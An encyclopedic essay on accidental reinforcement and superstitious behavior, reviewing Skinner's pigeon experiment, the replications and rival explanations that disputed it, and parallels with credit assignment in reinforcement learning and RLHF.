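# Accidental reinforcement and superstitious behavior in animal training and reward learning

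## What accidental reinforcement is

Accidental reinforcement is the strengthening of a behavior by a reward that the behavior did not produce. For example, a dog told to sit might turn a full circle, then sit and get a treat. The owner meant to reward the sit, but the treat came a second or so after both actions, and the dog may do both the next time it hears the command. If the owner rewards it again, spinning before sitting can become a habit, even though sitting alone would have earned every treat.

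Psychologists call this kind of habit superstitious behavior, meaning behavior that persists as if it produced a reward when it does not. The term does not explain the behavior, and psychologists have disputed its cause since B. F. Skinner's *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948) described such habits in hungry pigeons fed by a clock at regular intervals. Programs that learn from reward, including the language models behind chatbots, also pick up useless habits. In each case, a coincidence of behavior and reward may have produced the habit, or the learner's existing tendencies or a faulty reward may explain it better.

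### Contiguity and contingency

In animal learning, reinforcement is an event that follows a behavior and makes that behavior more frequent. In machine learning, the term also refers to an update that makes a rewarded output more probable. Both definitions depend on what the learner does afterwards, so a treat that excites a dog for a minute but doesn't change its habits isn't reinforcement.

A reward can stand in two different relations to a behavior. Contiguity is closeness in time between them, whether or not one depends on the other. Contingency is dependence: the reward is more likely if the behavior occurs than if it does not. The usual measure of contingency is a difference between two probabilities, written ΔP ("delta P"):

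ΔP = P(reward given behavior) − P(reward given no behavior)

*Context and Time in Causal Learning* explains that the value runs from +1 to −1. At +1, the reward always comes with the behavior and never without it. At zero, the behavior makes no difference to how likely the reward is, and a negative value means the behavior makes the reward less likely.

Contiguity can be frequent while contingency is zero. In some sessions of a rat experiment in *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, the first lever press in each one-second period had a 1-in-20 chance of producing a food pellet. A period without a press had the same chance of producing the same kind of pellet, so the contingency, ΔP, was 0.05 − 0.05 = 0. Suppose a rat pressed in 600 of the 1,200 periods in a 20-minute session. On average, 30 pellets would closely follow a press and 30 would come without one. The rat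 would have received the same 60 pellets on average if it had never touched the lever.

If the rat instead pressed in 1,080 of the 1,200 seconds, about 54 pellets would come with a press and only 6 without, even though pressing still made no difference. Accidental reinforcement could sustain a behavior that is already frequent, because the behavior often coincides with food and the animal has fewer chances to learn that the food would have come anyway.

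Whether it does depends on how much an animal can learn from contiguity alone. Skinner thought contiguity was sufficient. To call a reinforcement contingent on a response, he wrote, "may mean nothing more than that it follows the response". This is a much weaker sense of "contingent" than the one in the formula. The clock in his experiment delivered food whatever the birds did, which psychologists call response-independent reward, and he took the birds' rituals as proof that timing was enough.

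Animals also respond to dependence. In *Striatal Acetylcholine Dip-Rebound Is Induced by Direct-Pathway Neurons and Encode Action-Outcome Contingency*, mice that had learned to press a lever for food were instead given it at random times, on average every 80 seconds. Over eight days they pressed less and less but visited the food tray as often as before. The change also made food less likely to closely follow a press, so this result alone can't show whether the mice responded to the loss of dependence or to the rarer pairings. A cleaner procedure keeps the chance of food after a press the same and raises the chance of food without one. Rats also press less often under that procedure.

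In *Dynamic Interactions between Induction and Reinforcement in the Organization of Behavior*, López-Tolsa and Pellón (2025) gave each rat in one group a pellet 30 seconds after it had licked a water spout 20 times. Each rat in a second group was "yoked" to a partner in the first, so it received pellets at the same moments as its partner, whatever it did. After 15 sessions, the rats whose licks counted were licking about 40 times a minute and the yoked rats about 10. Making food depend on licking therefore increased licking considerably, even with a delay of half a minute.

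Yet López-Tolsa and Pellón agree with Skinner about the basic mechanism. They think closeness in time is enough for a reward to reinforce a behavior, and that a contingency is an arrangement that reliably keeps the two connected. The licking result is compatible with this view, since food reliably arrived half a minute after a bout of licks only for the first group. The yoked rats' 10 licks a minute also can't be treated as a pure measure of accidental reinforcement, because hungry rats that get food at intervals tend to drink a great deal without being trained to.

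Both relations may also matter, for different kinds of control. In *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*, Perez and Dickinson (2019) propose that the correlation between an animal's rate of responding and its rate of reward drives goal-directed action, while contiguity drives habit. Part of their evidence is a 1983 experiment. For some rats, each lever press had a fixed chance of producing food, so pressing more brought more food. For others, food became available only after some time had passed, so beyond a certain point extra presses earned nothing. The experimenters matched the chance of food per press between the groups, then put the rats off the food by making it sickening. Only the rats that had been able to earn more by pressing more cut back. If the theory is right, an accidental pairing could build a habit even in an animal that can learn what its actions bring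 about.

### From conditioning to reward learning

These animal experiments and present-day AI share a history as well as terminology. That history begins with the American psychologist Edward Thorndike, who timed cats escaping from puzzle boxes. His Law of Effect, as worded in 1911, holds that responses "accompanied or closely followed by satisfaction" become more firmly connected with the situation and so more likely to recur there. Thorndike stated the law in terms of contiguity, or closeness in time, so it applies even when the response didn't cause the satisfaction.

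In *Reinforcement Learning*, a retrospective on forty years in the field, Barto (2019) treats that law as the field's basic principle and traces its first appearance in computing to a report Alan Turing wrote in 1948, the year of Skinner's pigeon paper. Turing sketched a "pleasure-pain system" that would make a random choice when it had no instruction for a situation, and enter that choice tentatively. A pain stimulus would cancel all the tentative entries, and a pleasure stimulus would make them all permanent. Such a machine would be prone to accidental reinforcement, because a single pleasure stimulus would make every recent guess permanent, including those that had nothing to do with producing it.

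A later device had the same weakness and shows how repetition usually corrects it. In the early 1960s Donald Michie described a tic-tac-toe player made of matchboxes, recounted in Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* (second edition, 2018). Each position had its own box, which held colored beads representing the possible moves. A bead drawn at random decided the move. After each game the operator added or removed beads in the boxes that had been used, depending on the result. If the machine blundered but won because its opponent then made a mistake, the blunder would gain beads along with the good moves. Over many games, though, the blunder should lose more often than it wins, so its beads should gradually be removed.

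Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, named the underlying problem "credit assignment" in 1961. The problem is to work out which of the preceding actions a reward should strengthen. Sutton and Barto describe every method in their book as directed, in a sense, at this problem.

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto came to reinforcement learning through a project at the University of Massachusetts in the late 1970s, set up to assess the physiologist Harry Klopf's idea that individual neurons seek something like pleasure. Sutton had studied psychology as an undergraduate, and he told Crair (2025), in *Why we should thank pigeons for our AI breakthroughs*, that he had been "mining the psychological literature for animals" when most AI researchers ignored it. He described reinforcement learning as "basically instrumental learning", using the older name for what Skinner called operant conditioning.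 This shared history does not establish how similarly animals and AI systems learn. *The New Associationism* (Rothschild, 2026) argues that modern AI partly vindicates the gradual, feedback-driven learning that conditioning theorists had in mind, but that its successes also depend on computational architectures far beyond anything they envisaged.

In reinforcement learning, an agent is whatever learns and acts. Its policy is the rule, usually a set of probabilities, by which it chooses its next action or word. Sutton and Barto compare a policy to what psychologists call stimulus–response associations. The reward is a number that scores how things are going, and Barto stresses how little information it contains. In supervised learning, the other main way to train a program, each example comes with the correct answer, whereas a reward only evaluates what happened. Whoever issues it need not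 even know which actions the agent took. This makes rewards useful where nobody can write down the correct answer, but the agent has to guess what earned them.

A language model trained on human judgments is an agent of this kind, with words for actions. The method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and it has three steps:

1. People compare outputs, typically two answers to the same request, and choose the one they prefer.
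2. A separate model, the reward model, learns to predict those choices and to give any answer a score.
3. Training adjusts the policy so that answers with high scores become more probable.

The score usually applies to the whole answer. If an answer opens with a pointless phrase but gets a high score because its explanation is good, the training update can make the phrase more likely too.

### Telling the causes apart

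When a learner develops an unwanted behavior, the reward may be involved in three different ways. The spinning dog can illustrate all three.

Chance coincidence means that a behavior and a reward occur together by luck. This dog happened to spin before its first treat; another dog might have barked or lifted a paw. The reward therefore strengthens different behaviors in different individuals or, for a program, in runs with different random seeds, the starting numbers that fix the random choices in training. Skinner argued that nothing in the situation had determined the form of his pigeons' responses, and he cited the variety of those responses as evidence.

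Averaging over more tries also reduces the effect of luck. If a behavior makes no difference and reward arrives on 5 percent of occasions regardless, 20 tries will coincide with one reward on average, but about one learner in thirteen will see three or more, which is at least three times the true rate. Over 2,000 tries, the observed rate will be between 4 and 6 percent about nineteen times in twenty. But a learner that stops trying the alternatives after an early lucky streak loses this protection, because it never collects the evidence that would correct it.

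In misplaced credit, by contrast, one behavior does produce the reward, but another that accompanies it is strengthened too. Once the dog spins before every sit, each treat reinforces both the sit and the spin, so more training does not help. The contingency formula also gives a misleading result if applied naively. A dog that never sits without spinning gets a treat every time it spins and none when it does not, so ΔP for the spin is +1. Only a comparison of sits with and without a spin would show that the spin adds nothing, and this dog never sits without one. Misplaced credit lasts as long as the two behaviors keep occurring together. It should weaken once the trainer separates them, for instance by rewarding the dog when it happens to sit without spinning.

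Biased reward occurs when the trainer or grader consistently rewards a feature that nobody meant to reward. For example, the owner may find the dog's spin charming and, without noticing, give treats more readily after it. The spin then really does raise the chance of a treat, so the dog has made no mistake. Any dog this owner trained would tend to develop the same habit, and more training would only strengthen it. When the learner is a program, the behavior recurs in every run that uses the same reward. An audit of the reward can also reveal the bias by scoring outputs that differ only in the suspect feature and checking whether the ones that have it score higher.

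RLHF complicates this last distinction slightly. A reward model can pick up a quirk by chance from an unrepresentative batch of human comparisons. It then rewards the quirk consistently, so every policy trained on its scores faces a biased reward. Comparing policies trained with different seeds would not reveal the accident. Researchers would have to retrain the reward model on fresh comparisons to detect it.

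Uniform behavior alone doesn't prove that a reward is biased, because learners may share tendencies from the start. Thorndike's cats began by scratching and biting at the box, as cats generally do, and escape reinforced some of those acts over others. If a behavior appears in every animal or every run but an audit finds no reward for it, this suggests that the learners were already disposed to do it.

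These signs distinguish the categories in each case, from pigeons to chatbots. A case can change category over time, as the dog's spin does if it starts by luck and persists because it always accompanies a sit that earns the reward. Skinner used "superstition" to mean only chance coincidence. His clock delivered food regardless of what the birds did, so their rituals could not have accompanied a response that earned food, and no trainer's preferences could have influenced the feeding.

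## Skinner's pigeons and the replications that disputed his explanation

### Skinner's experiment and his feedback loop

Skinner kept eight pigeons hungry, at 75 percent of their well-fed weight. Each bird spent a few minutes a day in a cage with a food hopper, which swung into reach for five seconds at a time. In the main version of the experiment, a clock moved the hopper into reach every 15 seconds.

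Six of the eight birds developed responses so distinct that two observers could agree perfectly in counting them. One bird turned counterclockwise around the cage two or three times between feedings. Another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner. A third tossed its head as if lifting an invisible bar. Two swung the head and body from side to side, and one made pecking or brushing movements toward the floor without touching it. The remaining two birds showed no response as distinct. None of the six birds' responses had appeared in any strength before the regular feedings began.

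Skinner explained the pigeons' repeated movements by a feedback loop. A pigeon is always doing something when the hopper arrives, perhaps turning its head. The food strengthens that movement, so the bird turns its head more often and is more likely to be doing so when the hopper next arrives. A second coincidence strengthens the movement again. Many head turns bring no food, and some food comes while the bird is doing something else. The movement should still gain strength overall, provided the next feeding comes before extinction, the weakening of a response that goes unrewarded, has undone the effect of the last one.

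A box of colored beads, like one of Michie's, can show how such a loop produces a preference even when neither option earns anything. Suppose the box starts with one red bead and one blue. Someone draws a bead at random, puts it back with another of the same color, and repeats this thousands of times. An early run of reds makes red more likely from then on. The share of red eventually settles, with equal probability, anywhere between zero and 100 percent, so ten boxes would end up with ten different mixtures. By the same logic, birds in identical cages should develop different rituals.

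The loop should work best when feedings are close together. Skinner reasoned that pigeons behave much alike just after eating. Two seconds after the hopper withdrew, a bird would nearly always be near it, but after ten seconds the bird might be anywhere in the cage. A second feeding that comes early is therefore more likely to follow the same behavior as the first. Long intervals also leave more time for unrewarded responses. A bird that makes its movement six times every 15 seconds gets food after one movement in six. At the same pace, with a minute between feedings, it would get food after one in 24, and extinction would undo more of each reward's effect. One-minute intervals were in fact much less effective than 15-second ones. Once a response had formed, though, one bird kept it up at a high rate with two minutes between feedings.

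Skinner's explanation leaves less to chance than the word "superstition" suggests. If pigeons tend to do certain things 15 seconds after eating, delivering food every 15 seconds will tend to reward those things. Skinner acknowledged that the interval was in effect selecting from a limited set of responses. With a very brief interval, he expected the bird to hold its head toward the opening where the hopper had disappeared. Similar behavior across a group of birds therefore does not by itself refute his explanation.

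Skinner's most detailed evidence comes from one bird that got food once a minute. Its response began as a sharp turn of the head to the left. Over many hours the movement grew until the whole body followed, and eventually the bird was hopping from its right foot to its left. Skinner then stopped the feedings, and the bird hopped more than 10,000 times before it almost stopped. When free food resumed, the hop came back within a few feedings. After he extinguished the hop again and restarted the feedings, the bird began walking around the cage instead and never again hopped from side to side.

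A new response after retraining is what one would expect if chance selects the response, but this happened only once, in one bird, and only at the second attempt. Steele (2019), in *Superstition Experiment (Staddon and Simmelhag 1971)*, also lists several details missing from the published account, including the number of sessions, how Skinner identified the responses, and how close in time each response came to the food. The last omission is the most serious because Skinner's explanation depends on that closeness.

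### Interim and terminal behavior

Other laboratories soon saw similar rituals, and the explanation seemed so plausible that few researchers investigated further for two decades. In *The "Superstition" Experiment*, Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) recorded what pigeons did in each second between feedings. Six birds were kept at 80 percent of normal weight. Four received free food on two schedules, one after the other. On the fixed schedule, food came every 12 seconds. On the variable schedule, it came every 8 seconds on average, after gaps of 3 to 21 seconds. For comparison, the other two birds always had to peck a lighted key for food. Each daily session lasted 64 feedings, and the four birds had between 72 and 137 sessions of free food. Simmelhag watched them and pressed buttons to record sixteen kinds of behavior.

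Once the birds had settled down, their behavior fell into two classes. Terminal behavior occurred regularly just before food. It began six to eight seconds after the last feeding on the fixed schedule, or about two seconds after on the variable one, and usually continued until the hopper appeared. Interim behavior filled the earlier part of the interval and had generally stopped by the time food arrived. It included turning in circles, flapping the wings, pecking the floor and stepping along the wall. Interim behavior varied more from bird to bird than terminal behavior did.

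All four birds ended up with nearly the same terminal behavior, pecking at the wall that held the hopper, though at different spots. Some of Skinner's rituals may therefore have been interim behavior, which is often more striking than pecking. However, one of his birds began hopping 10 to 20 seconds after food and continued until the next feeding, so Staddon and Simmelhag classed its hop as terminal.

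The way pecking began is harder to reconcile with accidental reinforcement. In the first few sessions, three of the four birds spent more time with their heads in the hopper opening than on anything else. This behavior also coincided with food most often, so accidental reinforcement should have strengthened it. Instead, it stopped abruptly and pecking replaced it. Bird 49 made the change between its seventh and eighth sessions, having never pecked the wall before. By then it had received about 450 feedings, hardly any of which can have followed a peck. After they began pecking, none of the four birds changed to another terminal behavior in the 45 to 140 further sessions observed.

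Pecking also followed the likelihood of food closely. On the variable schedule, food never came between 13 and 21 seconds after the previous delivery. Two birds' terminal behavior dipped slightly at about that point, and one of them briefly went back to turning in circles. Birds that had to peck the key for food pecked no more than birds whose pecks at the wall had no effect on food, although the key-peckers directed their pecks at one place. Staddon and Simmelhag suggested that, on schedules like these, making food depend on a peck may mainly determine where a pigeon pecks.

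They thought Pavlovian conditioning described the pecking better. In Pavlov's experiments, a signal that regularly came before food began to produce salivation, as food itself does. This principle is called stimulus substitution. In the pigeons' cage, the only signal was the passage of time. Food makes pigeons peck, so they should start to peck when food is due, whatever they were doing at earlier feedings.

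Staddon and Simmelhag looked to evolution to explain interim behavior. An animal in the wild has needs besides food, and a period when food is unlikely is a good time to attend to them. They compared the birds' circling and flapping with the excessive drinking of hungry rats fed at intervals. The psychologist John Falk, who first described that drinking in 1961, had already considered accidental reinforcement and rejected it. According to *Making Animals Alcoholic*, he objected that the rats drank immediately after a pellet, when they should have drunk just before one if accidental reinforcement were the cause.

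### Autoshaping and the Brelands' "misbehavior"

Two other lines of work had already suggested that food can produce behavior it has never rewarded. One was autoshaping, which Brown and Jenkins reported in 1968. They lit a key for a few seconds before each delivery of food, and hungry pigeons usually began to peck it within a hundred pairings, although they did not need to peck to get the food. Accidental reinforcement could still have explained this, since a bird that happened to peck the lit key would get food a moment later. Williams and Williams ruled out that explanation in 1969. In their version, a peck turned off the light and cancelled the food. The pigeons kept pecking even though the contingency between pecking and food on each trial was as unfavorable as possible (ΔP = 0 − 1 = −1).

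The other came from the animal trainers Keller and Marian Breland, who in 1961 described animals that learned a task for food and then began to perform it worse. Steele gives the example of a raccoon that learned to deposit a coin for food but then started "washing" the coin first, as raccoons do with food, which delayed its reward. Baum (2012), in *Rethinking Reinforcement*, adds that pigs rooted at wooden coins and chickens scratched the ground where they were about to get food.

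The raccoon washed the coin, deposited it and then ate, so misplaced credit could help explain why the washing lasted, as it could for the dog that spins before it sits. Each species' existing way of handling food explains two things that misplaced credit can't: why raccoons wash and pigs root, and why the trouble began after the animals had learned a quicker way to get food.

Stimulus substitution has difficulties too, and Staddon and Simmelhag concluded that it could not explain every case. It does not explain why a pigeon should peck a wall or a lit key when the food comes from the hopper. An earlier experiment had produced key pecking by pairing the light with relief from electric shock, although it isn't clear that shock makes pigeons peck. Staddon and Simmelhag also accepted that free food could maintain behavior other than pecking for long periods, as it had in Skinner's cage and in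 other laboratories.

Their own proposal gave reinforcement a smaller role. An animal's motivation, history and surroundings first generate plausible behaviors, and reinforcement then eliminates most of them, much as natural selection acts on existing variation. Reinforcement also selects behaviors in Skinner's loop, but the loop explains little about where those behaviors come from.

### Behavior directed at the wall

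In 1985 Timberlake and Lucas reported, in *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior*, a series of experiments in which most pigeons did not peck, although their feeding schedule was similar to one that had produced pecking in another laboratory. If anticipation of food produces pecking, these birds should have pecked too. In the first experiment, four pigeons in a large chamber had five seconds' access to food every 15 seconds, the same timing Skinner used. An observer recorded each bird's behavior every three seconds for 20 sessions.

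All four birds behaved almost identically. After eating, they often circled away from the hopper, and then they returned to the wall that held it and stayed there until the next feeding. They stepped from side to side along the wall, bumped it with their breasts, scratched it with their feet, swung their necks and bobbed their heads, but none of them pecked it. Timberlake and Lucas called this wall-directed behavior, and it appeared within the first two sessions. One bird also spent much of its time standing almost still, a little to the side of the hopper.

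Most of the rituals in the 1948 paper are recognizable as parts of this pattern, including the pendulum swing of the head, the turn and the sideways step. Individual birds varied, some scratching more and others swinging their necks more, so an observer who noted only each bird's most conspicuous movement could easily have recorded a different ritual for each. Timberlake and Lucas also suspected, without strong evidence, that Skinner had watched his birds mainly in the early sessions, when behavior may be more varied.

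Their third experiment tested the claim that a pigeon develops a new response after extinction. Four birds that already showed wall-directed behavior had 12 sessions without food, and by the end they hardly moved. When the free food resumed, all four returned to the wall. Timberlake and Lucas counted this against accidental reinforcement, but the comparison isn't quite fair. Skinner's bird also returned to its old response after one extinction and changed only after another, whereas these birds had only one. The result does show that the common pattern is robust, and it gives no sign that chance determined the response anew when feeding restarted.

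Two further experiments changed the consequences of being at the wall. In one, food came as soon as a bird had stayed within 8 centimeters of the hopper for three seconds. If accidental rewards had been maintaining the behavior, rewarding it directly should have increased it, but three of the four birds spent a slightly smaller share of their time at the wall. They still walked away after each meal, and the intervals between meals were shorter. A variant that kept the rate of feeding constant made no consistent difference either. However, these birds already spent much of their time at the wall, so at least one may have had little room to increase.

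In the other experiment, birds received no food if they were near the hopper after the first three seconds of the interval. Four untrained birds all began to step, bump and bob along the wall anyway, and one persisted throughout. The other three gradually did less of it, so the consequences had some effect, but they replaced it with behavior pigeons had already shown in the earlier experiments. One stood still to the side, and two circled and bobbed toward the middle of the chamber.

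Timberlake and Lucas considered whether accidental reinforcement might still explain the common pattern. Birds could share a sensitivity to the same few coincidences, as Skinner's remark about a limited set of responses roughly implies. But that sensitivity would have to be strong enough for occasional accidents to produce the behavior in nearly every bird, even though deliberate rewards and penalties for the same behavior had so little effect. A sensitivity shared by the whole species would also be an existing tendency itself.

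They had more trouble explaining why the birds in the 1971 study had pecked. Shortening the meals to two seconds produced very little pecking. In another strain, White Kings, one bird in four pecked persistently, and that bird pecked more when food came every 9 seconds. Two of four White Carneaux given 50 sessions eventually pecked the wall in about a fifth of observations, one starting around session 20 and the other around session 45.

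Timberlake and Lucas concluded that strain, long training and short intervals all contribute. But strain can't explain the difference between the two studies, because Staddon and Simmelhag's four free-food birds were also White Carneaux. Training can't fully explain it either, because one of those birds pecked in its first session and another in its eighth. The shorter interval may be part of the explanation, since in later work, pigeons almost never pecked when feedings were more than 12 seconds apart. In any case, a pigeon that expects food does not always peck, which counts against stimulus substitution as a general explanation.

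### Foraging in a cage

Timberlake and Lucas favored the explanation that frequent food activates the pigeon's whole system for finding and handling food, of which pecking is only one part. On this account, which behaviors appear depends on how soon food is due and what the surroundings offer, so moving the hopper should change the birds' behavior even if the feeding schedule stays the same.

In their last experiment, they put the hopper in the middle of the floor, where a pigeon would more naturally look for food. Two of the four birds spent most of the interval walking around the center with their heads down, as pigeons do when they search for scattered seed. A third circled at first and then stepped and bobbed toward a side wall, and the fourth mixed the two patterns. The effect was clear in only half of this small group, but accidental reinforcement gives no reason to expect a foraging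 pattern in particular when the hopper moves.

The same account would also explain why pigeons circled away from a wall hopper. A pigeon that finds a seed usually feeds there briefly and then moves on to look for more. The cage held no other food, but the pigeons still began searching after every meal. Water, by contrast, stays in one place in nature, and pigeons that received water at intervals stayed near the source after drinking instead of circling away.

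The movements at the wall are harder to interpret. Timberlake and Lucas noticed that stepping, bumping and head bobbing resemble the way young pigeons beg their parents for food, but they could not say whether begging explained the whole pattern. They also acknowledged that their general assumption might be hard to prove. A large enough repertoire of natural behavior could explain almost any result after the fact, so the account is most convincing where it makes a prediction, as it did about the hopper in the floor.

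### The case for reward between feedings

Interim behavior seemed to be the clearest evidence against accidental reinforcement because, Baum argues, food cannot strengthen an activity that has stopped before the food arrives. He also doubts that rewards in everyday life strengthen whatever they coincide with. If a pizza arrives while someone is watching television, he asks, will that person be inclined to watch more television? He thinks food "induces" a range of activities connected with it, meaning that an animal spends more time on them simply because food occurs in the situation, without any strengthening.

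Peter Killeen and Ricardo Pellón replied to this kind of objection in *Adjunctive behaviors are operants* (2013). An operant is a behavior controlled by its consequences, like a lever press for food. "Adjunctive" is Falk's name for drinking and similar activities that appear between feedings. As López-Tolsa and Pellón explain the argument, each delivery of food strengthens everything the animal has done since the last delivery, but strengthens recent behavior most. The behaviors then compete for time. Those that occur just before food, such as a rat's visits to the food tray, increase fastest and push the others earlier in the interval. Drinking may therefore start out shortly before food and end up much earlier, where the food still strengthens it somewhat.

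This reverses the usual reading of Falk's observation. The rats drink just after a pellet because other behavior has taken over the time before the next one. If so, drinking should start closer to the next pellet and move earlier with training. López-Tolsa and Pellón tested this by giving ten rats a pellet every 30 seconds. In the group with longer sessions, the first lick early in training typically came 22 seconds after a pellet, 8 seconds before the next, and later settled at about 10 seconds after a pellet. With five rats in each group, this is modest evidence, but the shift fits the prediction.

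Wheel running shows a similar shift. In *Can Surprising Nonreward and Adjunctive Behavior Influence Each Other?*, Rick, Donaire and colleagues (2018) gave rats a pellet every minute and free access to a wheel. In the first four sessions, the rats ran about equally at all points in the interval, including the last seconds before food. By the middle of training, running peaked in the first half of the interval. Baum's objection describes where such activities end up, but they may have coincided with food much more often at the start. But the rats could also have learned when food was not due and moved their running to that period without accidental reward.

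Rick and colleagues tested another explanation, that interim behavior relieves the frustration of going without an expected reward. If so, rats that had already learned to persist through unrewarded trials in a runway should have run more in the wheel. They ran only slightly more, and a second experiment found no transfer in the other direction. Simpler physical causes are also inadequate, since dry food may make a rat thirsty but doesn't explain why it runs in a wheel.

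Other evidence shows that consequences can change interim behavior. Rats licked more when food depended on licking than yoked rats did, and delaying food after each lick can act as a punishment. But this does not settle how the drinking starts when food arrives regardless of what the animal does. *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules* points out that evidence that reward can maintain a behavior does not show that reward produced it.

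The accounts differ most clearly on three points:

| Account | What the animal should start doing | How much animals should differ | What should happen if food never follows the behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental reinforcement (Skinner) | Whatever it happened to be doing when food arrived | A great deal, and lastingly, unless the interval is very short | The behavior should not develop |
| Stimulus substitution | What it does to food itself, such as pecking | Little | It should develop anyway |
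| Foraging (Timberlake and Lucas) | Searching and food-getting movements that suit the surroundings | Little in the same cage | It should develop anyway, and any replacement should be another natural movement |
| Reward by proximity (Killeen and Pellón) | Things it already tends to do there, with those nearest food growing fastest | Somewhat, depending on early pairings | It should weaken as the delay to food grows |

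An experiment on when rats drink shows how hard it can be to tell these accounts apart. López-Tolsa and Pellón describe rats that got a pellet every two minutes. One group had water only in the first 30 seconds after food, and the other only in the last 30 seconds before it. Both groups drank to excess, though the second group drank less, and when the experimenters swapped the periods, the rats switched their drinking to the new one. Drinking is therefore not tied to the time when food is least likely, contrary to what the 1971 account would suggest. Killeen and Pellón can explain the result by drinking's proximity to food and its competition with visits to the food tray, but Baum can also explain it by saying that food induces drinking whenever water is available.

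Baum does not expect experiments to decide between his view and the traditional one. He regards the two as different paradigms, which researchers choose between by plausibility and elegance, because either side can devise a new theory after a failed prediction. That seems too pessimistic about the narrower question of whether early coincidences with food determine how much an animal later drinks or runs. An experimenter could prevent those coincidences from the first session and see whether the behavior still develops. Experiments of this kind found that pigeons' behavior at the wall and at the lit key still develops. López-Tolsa and Pellón (2024), in *Adjunctive behavior is not entirely dead, it just changed its name!*, favor reinforcement as the explanation for drinking and running but describe the choice between reinforcement and induction as still open to debate.

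### What survives of Skinner's claim

Skinner's explanation combined two ideas. The first was that closeness in time is enough for food to strengthen a behavior. Killeen and Pellón still defend a version of this idea, and none of the pigeon experiments rules it out. The second was that chance decides which behavior the food strengthens, which is what makes the behavior superstitious in Skinner's sense. This idea has much less support. Pigeons in the same cage mostly begin with the same few movements, which come from the way pigeons feed, and they may begin them even when doing so means they get less food.

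Reinforcement may still change the behavior substantially once it has begun. Killeen (2014), in *Pavlov + Skinner = Premack*, describes a recurring theme in research on how behavior develops, in which the situation first elicits a suitable pattern of action and reinforcement then refines it. On that view, accidental rewards could have turned a common sideways movement into one bird's energetic hop. But if accidental rewards kept reshaping the behavior, birds that started alike should have become less alike. Timberlake and Lucas had the impression that their birds became more alike, though they did not measure this precisely.

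Chance may have more influence over when an animal does something than over what it does. In another experiment described by López-Tolsa and Pellón, rats got a pellet after one minute had passed and they had licked a water spout at least ten times. They could lick at any point in the minute. Of the ten rats, three drank mostly just after the last pellet, three in the middle of the interval and four shortly before the next pellet. The drinking was not superstitious, because the schedule required it, but the schedule did not favor any particular time. López-Tolsa and Pellón think the differences probably arose early in training. If they arose because food happened to follow licking sooner in some rats than in others, Skinner's feedback loop produced them. But the rats may have differed from the start.

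## Pigeons and people who keep responding when reward no longer depends on them

Free food might sustain a behavior that it did not create. Experimenters test this by training an animal to make a response for food, then delivering the food on a timer regardless of what the animal does. When the free food begins, the animal is already making a response established by training rather than by chance. Skinner's feedback loop should be most likely to work under these conditions, because a pigeon that pecks constantly will nearly always have pecked shortly before a meal.

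### Pecking after a few earned meals

*Some Discriminative Functions of An Incidental Stimulus Adventitiously Associated with Reinforcement* (Cuellar, 1972) describes an early test by Herrnstein and Morse. A pigeon pecked a lit disk for food, and the first peck after each 11-second wait produced a meal. After nine sessions, the food came every 11 seconds whatever the bird did. The bird pecked slightly less over the next 21 daily sessions but kept up a substantial rate. Each session had 40 meals, so the bird received about 840 meals that did not depend on pecking.

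Herrnstein thought that training had made pecking the bird's dominant response, which free food could then maintain. Neuringer (1970), in *Superstitious Key Pecking After Three Peck-Produced Reinforcements*, showed that very little training was needed. He rewarded only each pigeon's first three pecks, then delivered food at irregular times regardless of pecking, and the pecking continued. Cuellar considers this result closer to Skinner's view that a single coincidence can start the process, and cites a 1969 experiment in which one earned meal was enough.

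In Neuringer's experiment, each peck also produced a flash of light. The flash had accompanied the earned meals, so it could have become rewarding in itself and kept the birds pecking. A 1989 replication left out the flash, and the birds still kept pecking. The replication also found that free food rarely, if ever, arrived at the very moment of a peck. Skinner's explanation allows for this, because it requires only that the peck and the food be close in time. A bird that pecks steadily every two seconds will, on average, have pecked one second before a free meal. But the explanation should specify how long a gap still counts as close.

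*Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules* raises a different objection to Neuringer's experiment and several similar ones. Autoshaping showed that a light that precedes food can make pigeons peck, so lights in the cage may have kept the birds pecking without accidental reinforcement. Because pigeons peck so readily around food, a movement unrelated to feeding would be a better response to test.

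### Trained movements and the pull of the hopper

Timberlake and Lucas trained two pigeons to peck the wall that held the hopper and two to turn in circles. By the third and final day of training, the first correct response after 15 seconds produced food, and each bird earned 40 meals that way. For the next 20 sessions, food came every 15 seconds regardless of what the birds did. An observer who did not know which response each bird had learned recorded their behavior. Both responses were frequent at first but rapidly gave way to the stepping, bumping and bobbing that untrained pigeons show along the hopper wall. The two turners still moved around more than the peckers.

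Timberlake and Lucas suggested three reasons why pecking had lasted longer in other laboratories. Long training may make pecking dominant, and long practice at a lit key may make the key a more attractive target. Other experimenters had recorded only pecks, so their birds may also have been stepping and bumping along the wall unrecorded. The first two reasons do not explain Neuringer's result, since his birds had earned only three meals.

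Eldridge, Pear and colleagues (1988), in *Effects of prior response-contingent reinforcement on superstitious behavior*, used a more unusual response and much longer training. They blackened the heads of three pigeons with shoe polish so that two cameras could track them. The birds first received free food every 15 seconds for 10 to 13 sessions, and all three developed the usual movements along the hopper wall. Next, they had to raise their heads into an invisible sphere, three centimeters across, near the back of the cage, which none of them had done before. Once they had learned this, they spent 13 to 40 sessions on a schedule in which the first contact with the sphere after 15 seconds brought food. The free food then resumed.

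For a session or two the birds mostly carried on as trained. Then the movements along the wall abruptly returned, and for several sessions the two patterns alternated. Eventually they joined into a sequence: after eating, the bird headed toward the place where the sphere had been, then went back to the hopper wall several seconds before the next meal. Two birds did this consistently until the phase ended, after 20 sessions for one and 33 for the other. In the third bird, the trips had almost disappeared by session 18 but partly recovered over the next nine sessions.

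The two studies' results differ less than their conclusions do. Eldridge and colleagues point out that Timberlake and Lucas's turners seem to have kept some of their turning, mostly soon after food. The pecking birds are the exception, which Eldridge and colleagues could not explain. One reason may be that those birds had only one full session with the 15-second wait. Another may be that pecking at the hopper wall competed with everything else pigeons do there while waiting for food. A trip to the back of the cage, by contrast, fits into the early part of the interval, when pigeons often leave the hopper anyway.

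Eldridge and colleagues also noticed that a bird's position affected how much of the free food it ate. The hopper stayed within reach for only five seconds, so a bird standing beside it ate sooner and ate more. This benefit of waiting at the wall helps explain why training did so little to change the last few seconds before a meal. They proposed that the extra food also strengthened the trip that regularly came before the wait. This would be misplaced credit, since the bird got the extra food by being near the hopper and the trip contributed nothing.

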